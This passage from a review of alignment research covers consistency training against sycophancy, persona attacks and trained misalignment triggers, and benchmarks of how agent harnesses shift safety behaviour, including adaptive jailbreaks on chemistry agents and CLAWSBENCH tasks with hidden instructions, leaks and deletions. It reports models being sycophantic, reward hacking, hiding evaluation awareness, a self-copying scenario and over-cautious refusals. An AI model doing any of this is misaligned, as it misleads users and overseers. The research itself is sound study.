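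In the frustration test, the question comes before the rejections, so matching activations over the question is equally useless. Gautam and colleagues extended the matching to the model's latest reply and the rejection that followed, a median of 612 tokens. But the clean prompt contains only the question, so most of those tokens have no counterpart in it. The training loss still fell, but frustration rose from 4.50 to 5.31 with ACT, 5.87 with MLPCT and 6.11 with AttCT.

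BCT trained the model to reply calmly at the end of a conversation full of rejections. The target was the model's own reply to the question alone, which another model sometimes rewrote to adjust the tone. This training lowered frustration to 0.54. The share of replies that were highly frustrated by turn 20 fell from 62% to zero for everyday requests and from 89% to zero for maths puzzles.

Removing the frustrated text from the conversation didn't have this effect. When Shah rewrote the untrained model's earlier replies to sound calm and then continued the rejections, frustration returned to high levels within five to seven turns. The pressure came from the whole situation, not from a short wrapper that one could delete to recover a clean prompt.

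Gautam and colleagues conclude that consistency training helps only when what it matches suits the structure of the failure. They recommend internal methods when a wrapper changes how the model reads a shared piece of text, and BCT when the failure develops over a response or conversation. In an agent harness, tool results and error messages also arrive after the user's request, so matching activations over the request alone would give no training signal about them.

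### A shared direction inside the network

Gautam and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism behind the methods. They ran Gemma 3 4B on 300 sycophancy prompts before and after each kind of training, and recorded the average change in activations:

$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{(m)}(x) - h^{(\mathrm{base})}(x)\big].$$

Here $h^{(m)}(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$ after training with method $m$, and $h^{(\mathrm{base})}(x)$ is the activation before training. The three internal methods moved activations in similar directions. In layer 13, the average cosine similarity between their changes was about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's change was unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposed to theirs in deeper layers, where the similarities were between −0.22 and −0.45.

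This is weak evidence that BCT corrects sycophancy in a different way, because BCT did not correct it on this model, where the biased reasoning rate on MMLU was 0.520 before training and 0.524 afterwards. The other three methods in the comparison did work. The earlier comparison by Irpan and colleagues is better evidence, because both BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy there.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether the change in activations causes the change in answers by copying single activations from a trained model into the untrained one. They used only prompts where the untrained model gave the user's wrong answer and the trained model gave the right one. Copying one residual-stream activation from the ACT model at layer 26 corrected the answer on 78% of these prompts, while copying from early layers had little effect.

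The result shows that one activation can carry most of the correction by that point in the network, but not how the model arrived at the correction, because an activation in a late layer may already encode the answer. In another test, the researchers added a method's direction at one layer and subtracted the resulting change in the residual stream at a later one. This removed nearly all of the effect, which is close to guaranteed because layers affect later ones only through the residual stream.

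These experiments compare methods trained on sycophancy. They show that different methods can correct the same fault in similar ways, but they don't explain transfer between threats. To explain why jailbreak training reduced sycophancy, researchers would need to compare how jailbreak training and sycophancy training change the same model.

### From one persona to 43 others

Transfer was much more consistent within a single threat. In a persona attack, the prompt contains biographical facts about a person, each harmless by itself. Given enough of them, a model may start to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues tested 24 harmful personas, including dictators and fictional villains, and 20 benign ones, such as scientists and artists. They asked the model who it was. They also asked it questions about power, and an AI judge scored those answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

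The training data combined 200 pairs built only from facts about Hitler with 200 ordinary instructions. The table shows the results with 32 facts in the prompt.

| Training | Adopts harmful persona | Alignment, harmful | Adopts benign persona | Alignment, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
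| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |

BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 personas, 43 of which were absent from training. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result, so the model seems to have learned not to take on an identity from biographical facts, rather than just to avoid Hitler or villains in general. MLPCT also reduced adoption to zero, but it lowered alignment scores when the facts described a benign person.

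However, the four test questions weren't new, because Gautam and colleagues drew the training questions from a pool of 19 that included them. BCT could have taught the model fixed answers to those four, whatever facts came before them. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new personas but not to new questions. Gautam and colleagues also name one model in the main text and another in the appendix. The appendix, which has the full results, lists Gemma 2 27B.

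In a related experiment, a small change in the prompt's layout reversed the effect of BCT. Gautam and colleagues took the frustration-trained Gemma 3 27B and gave it 10 facts about one of five notorious figures, either before or after the question. With the facts first, BCT raised average alignment from 52.6 to 62.5, mainly because of a large improvement on Hitler. With the facts after the question, BCT lowered average alignment from 77.8 to 48.0, with declines for all five figures. Ordinary instruction training lowered it to 67.8, so fine-tuning in general explains about a third of the drop.

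They suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with whatever the user asks, and that facts placed after the question read more like an instruction to play a role. Shah had earlier reported no significant change with the facts in this position, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The prompt contains the same information in either order, so a developer could easily have treated the two placements as the same perturbation.

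### Sycophancy that suggested-answer training missed

The Anthropic sycophancy benchmark shows a similar gap within a family. It measures how often a model agrees with the user's views on subjects such as politics and philosophy. A model that ignored those views would score about 50%. The five models in the sycophancy experiment averaged 90% without invariance training.

After training against suggested answers, average agreement was still roughly 80% for ACT and 84% for MLPCT and AttCT, even though these methods had nearly eliminated the bias they trained on. BCT's average was also about 80%, but most of its improvement came from Gemma 3 27B, where agreement fell from 91.7% to 46.2%. BCT lowered agreement by at most 5 points on the other four models.

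This kind of sycophancy increased after frustration training. Gemma 3 27B agreed with the user 90.7% of the time before training and about 94% afterwards, whichever consistency method Gautam and colleagues used. Agreement rose by the same amount in the instruction-training control, so consistency training probably contributed little to the increase.

### From a learned trigger to its paraphrases

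Sometimes the wrapper is a phrase that earlier training has turned into a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop this spread. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt that describes the harmful trait, so that the model associates the trait with that prompt. The model then behaves well without the prompt but badly when someone restores it.

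In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used BCT to stop a system prompt from triggering misaligned responses in inoculated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They sampled about 200 responses from each model without the system prompt, then trained the model to give the same responses with it. For extreme sports, the rate of misaligned responses with the system prompt fell from 29–40% to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partially.

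The benefit extended beyond the exact trigger. The 17 other system prompts tested included paraphrases and indirect prompts that asked the model to play a relevant character without mentioning the harmful trait. On the extreme-sports models, the misalignment rate was at most 3% for every paraphrase and indirect prompt. For all prompts except one that told the model to be malicious and evil, the rate was at most 4% on models trained on bad medical advice and at most 2% on models trained on bad financial advice.

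Under that prompt, the trained models still gave misaligned responses about 11–17% of the time. The original models, before any harmful fine-tuning, did so 60% of the time on average. Since an ordinary model also tends to do what such a prompt asks, the learned trigger doesn't fully explain the remaining misalignment.

The method still depends on the model behaving well without the trigger. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* found that consistency training generally amplified sycophancy in models that were already sycophantic.

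A commenter on Gautam and Shah's post also worried that the training might teach a model to ignore system prompts that ask for harmful advice or, worse, system prompts in general. One of the researchers replied that the model might ignore instructions about harmful advice, and suggested including an explanation for the refusal in the training targets. The post reports no test of whether the models still followed ordinary system prompts.

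## What should stay the same when the harness changes

BCT might teach a model to ignore system prompts, because consistency training assumes that the wrapper is irrelevant. Developers write system prompts to change what a model does, and a harness consists largely of such text. Researchers therefore have to decide what should be invariant before they test whether invariance carries over to a new harness.

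Even a user's suggested answer can be relevant, because users are sometimes right. Gupta and colleagues took questions that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B got wrong unaided, then added a suggestion naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training with BCT, ACT, attention matching or rate matching made them follow both kinds far less. For each method, the drops for correct and wrong suggestions differed by at most 7 percentage points, and where they differed, the drop was usually larger for correct suggestions.

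The training data partly explain this. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions in training were correct, roughly what random guessing would produce, so a model lost little by ignoring them all. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of BCT that used the answer key to correct the model's target whenever the suggestion was right. The models then kept more of their tendency to follow correct suggestions, but they also followed more incorrect ones. When a model can't answer a question, nothing in the prompt shows whether the suggestion is correct. Harness text, by contrast, often states the facts that should affect the decision.

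### Invariance and equivariance

A program that labels photographs should be invariant to rotation, but a program that draws an outline around the subject should rotate the outline along with the picture. This second requirement is called equivariance. For a model $f$ and a change $g$ to its input $x$, it is

$$f(gx) = \rho_g\, f(x),$$

where $\rho_g$ is the change to the output that $g$ calls for. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho_g$ does nothing. When only the format of a tool changes, an agent's decision should be invariant and the tool call that expresses it should be equivariant.

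### Deleting customer records

Suppose a user wants to delete the records of every customer whose last order was before 2020. The request could reach the model in at least three settings.

| Setting | What the model can use | Output that carries out the request |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | No tools | Instructions or a database query for the user to run |
| First harness | A tool named `delete_records` that takes customer numbers | `delete_records(ids=[1041, 1187])` |
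| Second harness | A tool named `crm_purge` that takes a filter | `crm_purge(filter="last_order < 2020-01-01")` |

If a tool in one harness has the same effect as a tool in another, the model should make the same decision in both, and only the syntax of a call should differ. For example, a model that would refuse to call `delete_records` in one harness should also refuse to call `crm_purge` in the other.

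Moving from chat to either harness changes the consequences of a mistake as well as the syntax. A wrong answer in chat deletes nothing until someone acts on it, but a tool call can take effect immediately. A model can reasonably write the query freely in chat but check the list of customers before running it. The decision to run it should also depend on whether the user has permission to delete these records and whether the deletion can be undone. If a person approves each call before it runs, the model can propose the deletion and leave the final check to that person. Otherwise, it may need to ask first.

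Let $z(x)$ stand for what the prompt tells the model about effects, permissions and confirmation, and let $D$ extract the decision from a response. The requirement is then

$$D\big(f(gx)\big) = D\big(f(x)\big) \quad \text{whenever } z(gx) = z(x).$$

When $g$ changes $z$, the condition doesn't apply, and a different decision may be the right one.

Checking that $z$ is the same on both sides takes some care. The tool `delete_records` might move records to a recycle bin, while `crm_purge` erases them permanently. The filter might catch customers that the list left out, such as those with a missing order date. Renaming can also remove information. If a schema calls the tool `tool_17` and gives no description, the model can't tell what a call would do and should find out before making one. Training the model to behave identically in these cases would teach it to ignore real differences.

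### Why BCT has no ready-made target

BCT trains the model to reproduce its clean response token by token. If the clean prompt comes from the first harness, the target is a call to `delete_records`, but the second harness has no tool of that name. One can still compute the loss, but lowering it would teach the model to call a tool that doesn't exist. The target has to go through a translation first:

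$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\big(\rho_g(y) \mid gx\big), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

BCT doesn't supply the translation $\rho_g$, so the developer has to write it for each pair of schemas. This is easy if only the tool's name has changed, but turning a list of customer numbers into a filter requires knowledge of the database, and many different filters would select the same customers. There may be no translation between chat and a harness, because a prose answer doesn't have to specify which customers to delete.

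ACT has a related difficulty, even though its targets are activations rather than responses. Tool schemas usually come before the user's request, so the two prompts share the request as their ending. ACT would pull the activations on the request towards their values under the other schema, which could leave the model with less information about the tools it actually has.

Long runs create a second problem, because differences between harnesses can accumulate. After the first tool call, one harness might return the full records while the other returns only a count. The model may then take a different next step, which brings back different results again. By the tenth turn, the model's own earlier choices have shaped most of the text, so deleting a wrapper no longer produces the clean version of the prompt. The developer could repeat the task from the start in a reference harness, but the new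 run may have a different length, and there is no general rule for matching its turns to those of the original. Two runs in the same harness can also diverge, since the model samples its responses. The developer can still compare how often runs end in a particular outcome, such as a deletion without approval.

### Matching rates instead of text

Imran and colleagues designed rate matching around comparisons of this kind. The developer chooses a yes-or-no property $T$ of a response, such as whether the final answer is the option a cue favours. The model gives $N$ responses to each version of a prompt, and the method computes the share with that property, $p_x$. One or more versions serve as the reference and supply a target rate, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Response $i$ to any other version then receives the reward

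$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\mathrm{ref}})(T_i - p_x), \qquad p_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i.$$

Suppose the model picks the favoured option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. If it picks that option in response to the cued prompt, it gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$. Any other response to that prompt gets $+0.14$. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-rewarded responses more likely, which lowers the 40% rate towards 5%. Nothing has to match word for word, so the prompts with and without the cue could in principle use different tool formats.

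The reward also avoids BCT's penalty on mentioning the cue. After rate matching, neither model mentioned cues significantly less often on any untrained bias. GPT-OSS-20B did mention the trained cue less often in answers that switched towards it, so the method doesn't fully solve the problem. Imran and colleagues point out that rewarding outcomes can still put pressure on the reasoning if outcomes and reasoning are closely linked in the sampled responses.

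Rate matching also requires a lot of sampling. It used only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but needed 128 responses to each of two versions of every question, or 16,384 responses in all.

The reference can be the average rate across all versions, or the lowest rate, instead of the rate on the clean prompt. Imran and colleagues used only the clean version as the reference, and their experiments involved no tools.

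The choice of reference would matter a great deal for the deletion task. Suppose a model deletes records without approval in 5% of runs under one harness and 35% under another. If the target is the average, 20%, training would reward unapproved deletions under the safer harness. Using the lowest rate avoids this, but it would be a bad target for deletions the user is entitled to make, because the lowest rate might come from a harness whose tool format the model can't handle. Training would then spread that failure to the other harnesses.

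Matching rates can also hide the reason for a change. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, rate matching transferred better to untrained cues than the other three methods. On Gemma, however, much of its advantage came from a preference for the letter D. When there was no cue, the trained model answered D on 54% of questions, which made it less likely to follow cues that named other letters. On Llama, rate matching kept a clear lead after a correction for such preferences.

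### Four differences between chat and an agent

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model in chat and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent. The paper uses the term scaffold-generalization for the assumption that the answers carry over. This assumption would require behaviour to be invariant to differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

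A test question is usually short and states the morally important facts, while an agent has to pick them out from other material. In one example, the test question is whether the model would secretly copy itself after learning that its company will replace it tomorrow. The agent version is a workplace feed in which a cheerful email about the upgrade appears among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Models often change their answers after trivial rewording, so a chat answer is less likely to predict behaviour in the feed. If a model gives conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one of them must be wrong about what the model would do.

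The outputs differ because a test typically offers a few ready-made options, whereas an agent assembles its actions from tool calls. A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. In the deletion task, an agent might change the last order date on a record and then run a filter that removes the record.

Agents also receive feedback and adapt to it, which a single answer can't show. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite jailbreaks that succeed by escalating gradually over a conversation, and evidence that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Finally, the harness affects internal processing by prompting the model to plan, breaking tasks into parts, and storing notes between steps.

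The evidence for this last difference is partly about task success. In one cited study, a scaffold that structured the model's reasoning raised its success rate at an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74%. Comparisons of a model's refusals with and without a harness are more relevant to safety, and some find large differences.

When a model behaves differently in chat and as an agent, the chat test is a bad predictor of its agent behaviour, but the difference isn't always a fault in the model. If a model says in chat that it would delete the old records, then asks for confirmation when it has a live tool, scaffold-generalization has failed even though the extra caution is appropriate.

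Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the argument to alignment training, which mostly rewards short replies to short prompts. Adding a harness to training might not be enough, because other companies can connect a model to harnesses that its developer never sees. But they concede that their theoretical arguments and evidence are preliminary, and that whether scaffold-generalization holds is still an open empirical question. The general size of the alignment gap between chat models and agents is also unclear. They accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks that arise only in chat.

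### When the behaviour is already consistent

Making a model's decisions consistent across harnesses helps only if those decisions are good. Africa and Mani tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, starting from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then applied BCT, ACT and five other consistency methods that had the model generate its own training examples, for instance by choosing its most confident response or revising a first draft.

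The study covered four kinds of fault. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrowly harmful data. The models with spurious correlations relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and the sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

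The table shows how often training reduced each fault across all methods, and the average percentage-point change in each fault's rate under ACT and BCT.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

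Reward hacking and emergent misalignment generally weakened and sycophancy generally grew, though BCT's effect on sycophancy varied too much between runs for its direction to be statistically clear. The paper reports 602 runs, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682. The total of 682 would make sense if the first column includes 40 ACT and BCT runs for each fault. If so, the other five methods reduced reward hacking in only slightly more than half of their runs.

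Africa and Mani suggest that these changes come mainly from distribution shift, meaning that the examples a model generates for training differ overall from its usual output. They had first considered whether selection was the cause, since training on the highest-scoring of several responses should make a model worse if high-scoring responses tend to be worse. But scores had little relation to misalignment in most cases, and on reward hacking the methods worked about as well without any selection.

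In the paper's control, training on a single response per prompt, with no selection, produced similar patterns for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the method selected the most confident response and by 7.8 points when the model revised its drafts. Selection or revision therefore seems to matter for sycophancy, even if it has little effect on the other faults.

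Neither ACT nor BCT selects among responses, so their increases need another explanation. Africa and Mani point out that the models were already sycophantic, often even in their responses to clean prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's example of a clean prompt, which just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no claim to agree with.

Another proposal is that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. When two Llama models of different sizes produced training examples for the same prompts, their responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the proposal, but it compares two models, whereas the proposal is about how one model behaves under different prompts.

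The growth in sycophancy may matter less for finished products, because it averaged 19.8 points in the base Llama models but was close to zero in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. A more widespread side effect was greater compliance with harmful requests. The average benchmark score for compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

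### Signs that a run is a test

A harness can also contain signs that the model is being evaluated, such as a database called `test_customers`. By the standard above, these signs are relevant, because deleting fake records harms nobody. But the developer runs the test to learn what the model would do with real customers, so they may want to train it to behave the same way with or without such signs.

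Elstner, a co-author of the rate-matching method, objects to using BCT for this purpose. The model would still notice signs of evaluation, but training would push it to write its reasoning as if it hadn't, and it might learn more generally to hide what it knows about its situation. With sycophancy, the cue is at least supposed to be irrelevant, whereas a sign of evaluation is true information about the model's circumstances. Elstner doubts that this distinction is entirely clear-cut, since in both cases the developer decides that something shouldn't influence behaviour.

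He suggests rewarding only the final action, so that the model can mention the test freely as long as it acts the same way. Rate matching does this in principle, though Imran and colleagues haven't applied it to evaluation awareness. The reasoning could still change, as the drop in GPT-OSS-20B's mentions of the trained cue shows.

Elstner also worries that the model might become consistent by treating every training situation as a test. Its behaviour would then match with and without the sign, leaving nothing for training to correct, but it could still behave differently in real use if it detected that nobody was testing it. Rate matching has the same weakness, because a model that always treats its situation as a test also produces equal rates.

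## How much a harness changes safety behaviour

Several 2026 experiments measured how much a model's decisions vary between harnesses without training to make those decisions consistent. They kept the model fixed and changed the harness. The differences ranged from less than one to 70 percentage points.

### Three harnesses and four benchmarks

The largest comparison is by Gringras, who scored 60,112 responses from six models. Three were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the others were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. He used four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third, made from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful.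 The fourth measures sycophancy towards a user who has stated their opinions, and its results exclude Gemini.

Each model answered the questions in a direct call and through three harnesses. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and calling tools. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may then revise it. Map-reduce splits the question among several workers.

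| Set-up | Safe responses | Change from the direct call, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and the average differences for the ReAct and multi-agent harnesses were within that limit. But his ReAct harness offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of runs. In the rest, the harness made a single call to the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that depend on tools.

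### Why splitting the question lowered the scores

Map-reduce lowered scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and roughly 8 on BBQ. It raised the score by 8.4 points on the refusal benchmark, where models answer in free text. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so Gringras tested a version that added them back to every worker's prompt. The table shows how many of 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ each model answered safely.

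| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably account for much of the drop in four of the five models, although the estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, and this instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

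Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. On another sample of 200 questions, asking for written reasoning in a single call changed five models' scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

A developer can fix this fault by passing the options to the workers. Training the model to cope without them would be a roundabout solution, and might not be possible for questions that make little sense without the options.

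### The effect of question format

Gringras also measured the effect of changing a question's format without splitting the question up. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table includes two controls that don't measure safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
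| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, changing the format shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than most harnesses did on average. It also changed which model scored highest. GPT-5.2 led on multiple-choice sycophancy with 57.1%, but Opus 4.6 led on the open-ended version with 75.0%, up from its 42.1% on multiple choice.

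Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, even though scores on both were higher without answer options. The drop therefore can't be explained by open-ended questions being harder to answer safely. It may occur when the final call turns the workers' answers into a choice, for example when those answers don't match any of the options.

The two formats also had different scorers. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore combine the effects of format and scorer, which the experiment can't separate.

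### Changes in the score and changes in the model

A harness changes a model's disposition if the model decides differently given the same relevant information. Some of the measured differences have other causes. For instance, Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if the scoring program couldn't read it. Without those answers, the loss for Opus 4.6 under map-reduce shrinks from 14.7 to 10.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and Gemini's loss of 1.6 points under ReAct becomes a gain of 0.6.

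The scoring method can affect results more than the harness does. Gringras checked five exploratory findings using both a keyword list and a language model judge to detect refusals. Relying on the keywords alone would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five. In a small test of commercial agent frameworks, a scoring script mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer choice. The gap between two frameworks was 48 points with this bug and 15 after Gringras fixed it.

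Other differences look like real responses to the harness's instructions. In one experiment, every harness made the same four calls, but the instructions ranged from minimal to an aggressive check for bias. The aggressive version lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, while the minimal version changed it by less than 4 points. Much of the drop came from excessive caution. When the passage contained the answer, the models said they couldn't tell in 31.6% of cases, up from 9.4% in a direct call. An equally aggressive check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in every model.

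### Opposite shifts on the same questions

The sycophancy benchmark shows how much an average can hide. The table gives the share of answers that were not sycophantic.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
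| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce seems to have removed most of the difference between the four models other than GPT-5.2. Their scores ranged from 11% to 49% in direct calls, but from about 30% to 33% under map-reduce.

One possible reason is that splitting a question can either remove the user's opinions or repeat them. Gringras searched the workers' sub-questions for the user's political leaning, values and stated views. Final answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned any of these, and 60.3% otherwise. Half of Opus 4.6's sub-question sets mentioned them, compared with about a quarter of Llama 4's. This analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't explain DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's sub-questions mentioned them most often, but its score fell by only 4.2 points.

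### Harmful requests inside scientific agents

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether a model will help someone cause harm, which benchmark questions about bias and misconceptions don't measure. They used 50 harmful chemistry requests, four OpenAI models and five harnesses built for scientific research. In the direct condition, they sent each request three times as written and counted it as successful if any response was harmful. In the adaptive condition, an automated attack revised the request based on the model's earlier replies. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that succeeded, with the direct condition first and the adaptive condition second.

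| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 56 | 4 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 4 / 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 / 36 | 8 / 60 | 14 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 / 76 | 8 / 60 | 10 / 42 | 4 / 26 |
| Biomni | 24 / 76 | 14 / 56 | 8 / 50 | 4 / 28 |
| STELLA | 2 / 62 | 4 / 54 | 8 / 50 | 2 / 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 / 58 | 50 / 38 | 28 / 28 | 4 / 8 |

Testing only direct requests would have missed most of the harnesses' effect on safety. Excluding DrugAgent, the harnesses raised success by an average of 3.5 points under the direct condition and 32 points under the adaptive one. Adaptive success against GPT-5.5 rose from 2% without a harness to between 38% and 60% with one. But the CACTUS harness lowered adaptive success against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

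The 2% figure probably understates how vulnerable GPT-5.5 was without a harness. A fixed rewording of the same requests succeeded against it 26% of the time, so the adaptive attack, which Lee and colleagues ran only once per system because of the cost, may have gone badly. It is fairer to compare each system's highest success rate across the four prompting conditions. That rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 without a harness and 52–60% inside the harnesses, which is still a large difference.

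It is also unclear how useful the harmful answers were. GPT-5.5 judged all of them, and no chemist checked whether they were correct. DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 much more compliant but cut its accuracy on 50 graduate-level science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of its harmful answers may have been wrong. STELLA raised the same model's accuracy to 76% but left direct compliance at 2%, so a harness can change task success and safety independently.

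Refusal rates alone can also wrongly suggest a severe loss of safety. With DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 9% of direct requests, down from 46%. Yet harmful responses didn't become more common, averaging 1.3% compared with 2.7% for the bare model.

Lee and colleagues tried to find the responsible component by disabling parts of two harnesses. With GPT-5.5, adaptive attacks on STELLA succeeded 54% of the time with everything enabled, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. Disabling Biomni's tools raised the success rate from 56% to 60%. Tools and memory therefore don't seem to be the main cause in these two harnesses. The system instructions, extra context, repeated calls and control loop remain candidates.

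### Agents that can send, share and delete

An agent with access to someone's email can do harm without producing any harmful text. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. In 24 safety tasks, agents have chances to leak confidential files, delete protected messages or obey instructions hidden in documents. Another 20 tasks measure how well agents complete ordinary work.

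They varied the harness and two additions to it, skills and a meta prompt. Skills are files that explain each service's commands, and the meta prompt contains five safety rules and five rules for completing tasks. The table shows the percentage of safety runs that ended in a harmful action, with dashes for combinations they didn't run. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

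| Harness and model | Neither | Meta prompt only | Skills only | Both | Task success, neither and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 0 and 39 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 14 | 18 | 10 | 8 and 58 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 0 and 56 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | – | – | 23 | 0 and 63 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0 | – | – | 7 | 1 and 53 |
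| OpenClaw, GLM-5 | 0 | – | 29 | 23 | 3 and 60 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 13 | 48 | 33 | 2 and 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 15 | 21 | 13 | 10 and 61 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | – | – | 23 | 17 and 64 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 0 | – | – | 21 | 7 and 55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 10 | – | – | 10 | 30 and 59 |

Most of the agents in the first column couldn't work out how to use the services, so they completed few ordinary tasks and took few harmful actions. Their near-zero rates therefore don't show that the models were careful. In Codex, which has built-in tool definitions, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of ordinary tasks without either addition and took harmful actions in 10% of safety runs.

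Li and colleagues conclude that skills raise the rate of unsafe actions and that the meta prompt counteracts the increase. Their statistical evidence is that adding both raises the rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. But this could happen even if the meta prompt's safety rules did nothing, because either addition alone is enough to get an idle agent working. A more informative comparison is among agents that already had skills, where the meta prompt lowered the rate in four of six combinations and raised it in the other two.

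Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows the clearest difference between harnesses. With skills only, it completed a similar share of ordinary tasks on OpenClaw (22%) and Gemini CLI (26%), but took harmful actions in 18% of safety runs on OpenClaw and 48% on Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues read the source code and attribute the gap to permissions. OpenClaw blocks most shell commands by default, whereas Gemini CLI allows an action if its safety checker isn't working. They didn't test this explanation by switching the policies. If they are right, the model may attempt the same actions in both harnesses, and invariance training would not close the gap. For the other models, with both additions in place, the harness changed the rate of harmful actions by at most 3 percentage points.

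A different case looks more like a change in the model's decisions. On OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after receiving a warning that authentication was disabled, but on Codex it continued after the same warning.

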